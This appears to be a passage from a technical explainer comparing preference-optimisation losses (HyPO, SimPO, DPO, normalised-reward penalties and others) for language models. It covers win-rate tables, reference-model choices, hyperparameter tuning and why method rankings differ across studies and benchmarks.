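| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, base with SFT | 24.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

These HyPO runs also use a SimPO-trained model as the reference and subtract a further 10 from the log-probability margin of every pair. On the Llama models, removing both changes lowered HyPO's average win rate by 4.2 points, while DPO was 8.9 points below the full method. So replacing negative margins with zero accounts for only about half of the gain over DPO.

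In a test on Llama 3 8B with the same SFT reference and settings, HyPO's answers won 55.9% of comparisons with DPO's. The share of evaluation pairs in which the chosen response was more probable than the rejected one rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. This is good evidence that the change helps, though the effect is much smaller than the table suggests. For Mistral 7B Instruct, HyPO led SimPO by 0.5 points with the length correction and 7.9 points without it, as one would expect if HyPO's answers were longer.

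HyPO loses DPO's link to the KL-penalised objective. In the earlier three-response example, the best policy makes response 3 about three times as likely as response 1. With the same labels on that pair, HyPO's loss is lowest when response 3 is almost seven times as likely. HyPO also depends more on correct labels. Yuan and colleagues point out that if a label is wrong and the reference model correctly gives the rejected response a higher probability, HyPO pushes the policy harder towards the mistake than DPO does.

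HyPO still needs the reference model's scores for every pair, though stored scores are enough. Using a SimPO-trained reference means training that model first.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, add a different kind of reference term to both SimPO and length-normalised DPO. They found that both responses in a pair can lose probability under either type of loss. With p again the exponential of the average log-probability, their penalty is

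λ × ( log[ (p_θ(y_w) + p_θ(y_l)) / (p_ref(y_w) + p_ref(y_l)) ] )²

The penalty is zero when the two responses together are as probable as they were under the reference model. If their average log-probabilities fall from −0.9 and −1.0 to −1.9 and −2.4, the sum of the two p values falls from 0.77 to 0.24, and the penalty is 1.37λ. Training can still shift probability from the rejected response to the chosen one without a penalty.

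Im and colleagues report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The penalty makes SimPO depend on reference scores again, but developers can store these too.

### Why the rankings disagree

The same method can score very differently in different studies. For the base version of Mistral 7B, trained with SFT on UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback, three groups report these length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

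| Who trained the models | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| Li and colleagues | not retrained | 17.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 22.6% | 27.3% |

SimPO did better than DPO in both studies that trained the two methods. But the best DPO result is higher than two of the three SimPO results, so comparing a DPO result from one paper with a SimPO result from another can easily put the methods in the wrong order.

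Tuning explains part of the spread. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β for each of eight losses and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. The best β for DPO was 0.05 for summarisation with a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for chat with Llama 3.1 8B. A DPO baseline left at the common value of 0.1 would have been at a serious disadvantage in the chat runs.

With this tuning, using a reference model in the loss made little difference. The study divides the losses into pairwise ones, which depend on the difference between two responses' scores, and pointwise ones, which raise or lower each response's score separately.

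| Loss | Type | Reference model | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | Yes | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | Yes | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | No | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO without its SFT term | Pairwise | No | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Yes | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | Yes | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Yes | 91.4% | 15.2% |
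| ASFT | Pointwise | No | 87.2% | 13.5% |

On Arena-Hard, the two pairwise losses without a reference model scored about two points higher than the two with one, but each score has a margin of error of about two points. The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses was larger, and it also appeared with Mistral 7B. On that model, IPO, which uses a reference, did best on AlpacaEval 2, and SimPO did best on Arena-Hard. Nearly every method scored above 90% on summaries, so that task can't be used to rank them.

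Comparing methods under shared settings is different from comparing them after tuning each one. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 20 preference losses, five times each, and tested the results on GSM8K. None was significantly better than DPO, which solved 49.8% of the problems. Two reference-free losses had the highest and lowest averages of all those tested, ORPO at 53.9% and SimPO at 38.2%.

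SimPO's result is probably due in large part to its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a β at least 20 times as high. Li's settings made the target gap, γ/β, 5 per token, so the average token of the chosen response would have to be almost 150 times as probable as that of the rejected one. A pair starts with a weight of about 0.62, and its weight is still 0.57 when the chosen response's average log-probability per token is 2 higher than the rejected one's, so the weight hardly falls as the model learns to prefer the chosen response.

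The settings can't be the whole explanation, because with the same values SimPO came first among the methods tested on the 7-billion-parameter model, scoring 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. That gap is small for a test of 1,319 problems, and the score counted only answers in the expected format, which SimPO's model followed especially well. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between SimPO and DPO was only 0.2 points on MATH, a harder set of problems, compared with more than ten on the easier set.

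A ranking can also reverse depending on the benchmark and the judge. When Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct, CPO scored three points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction, but four points above it without the correction and six points above it on Arena-Hard. CPO's answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's, and Arena-Hard had no penalty for length. The methods' scores on MT-Bench were too close to rank them reliably.

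Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes from one family over a dense grid of DPO settings and found that the settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those with the best benchmark results. Mahadik concludes that developers need to tune DPO for each model, dataset and evaluation goal. SimPO adds another setting to tune, γ, whose effect depends on β. *ξ-DPO* (2026) proposes a loss with a single setting, which developers can calculate from the distribution of reward gaps before training.
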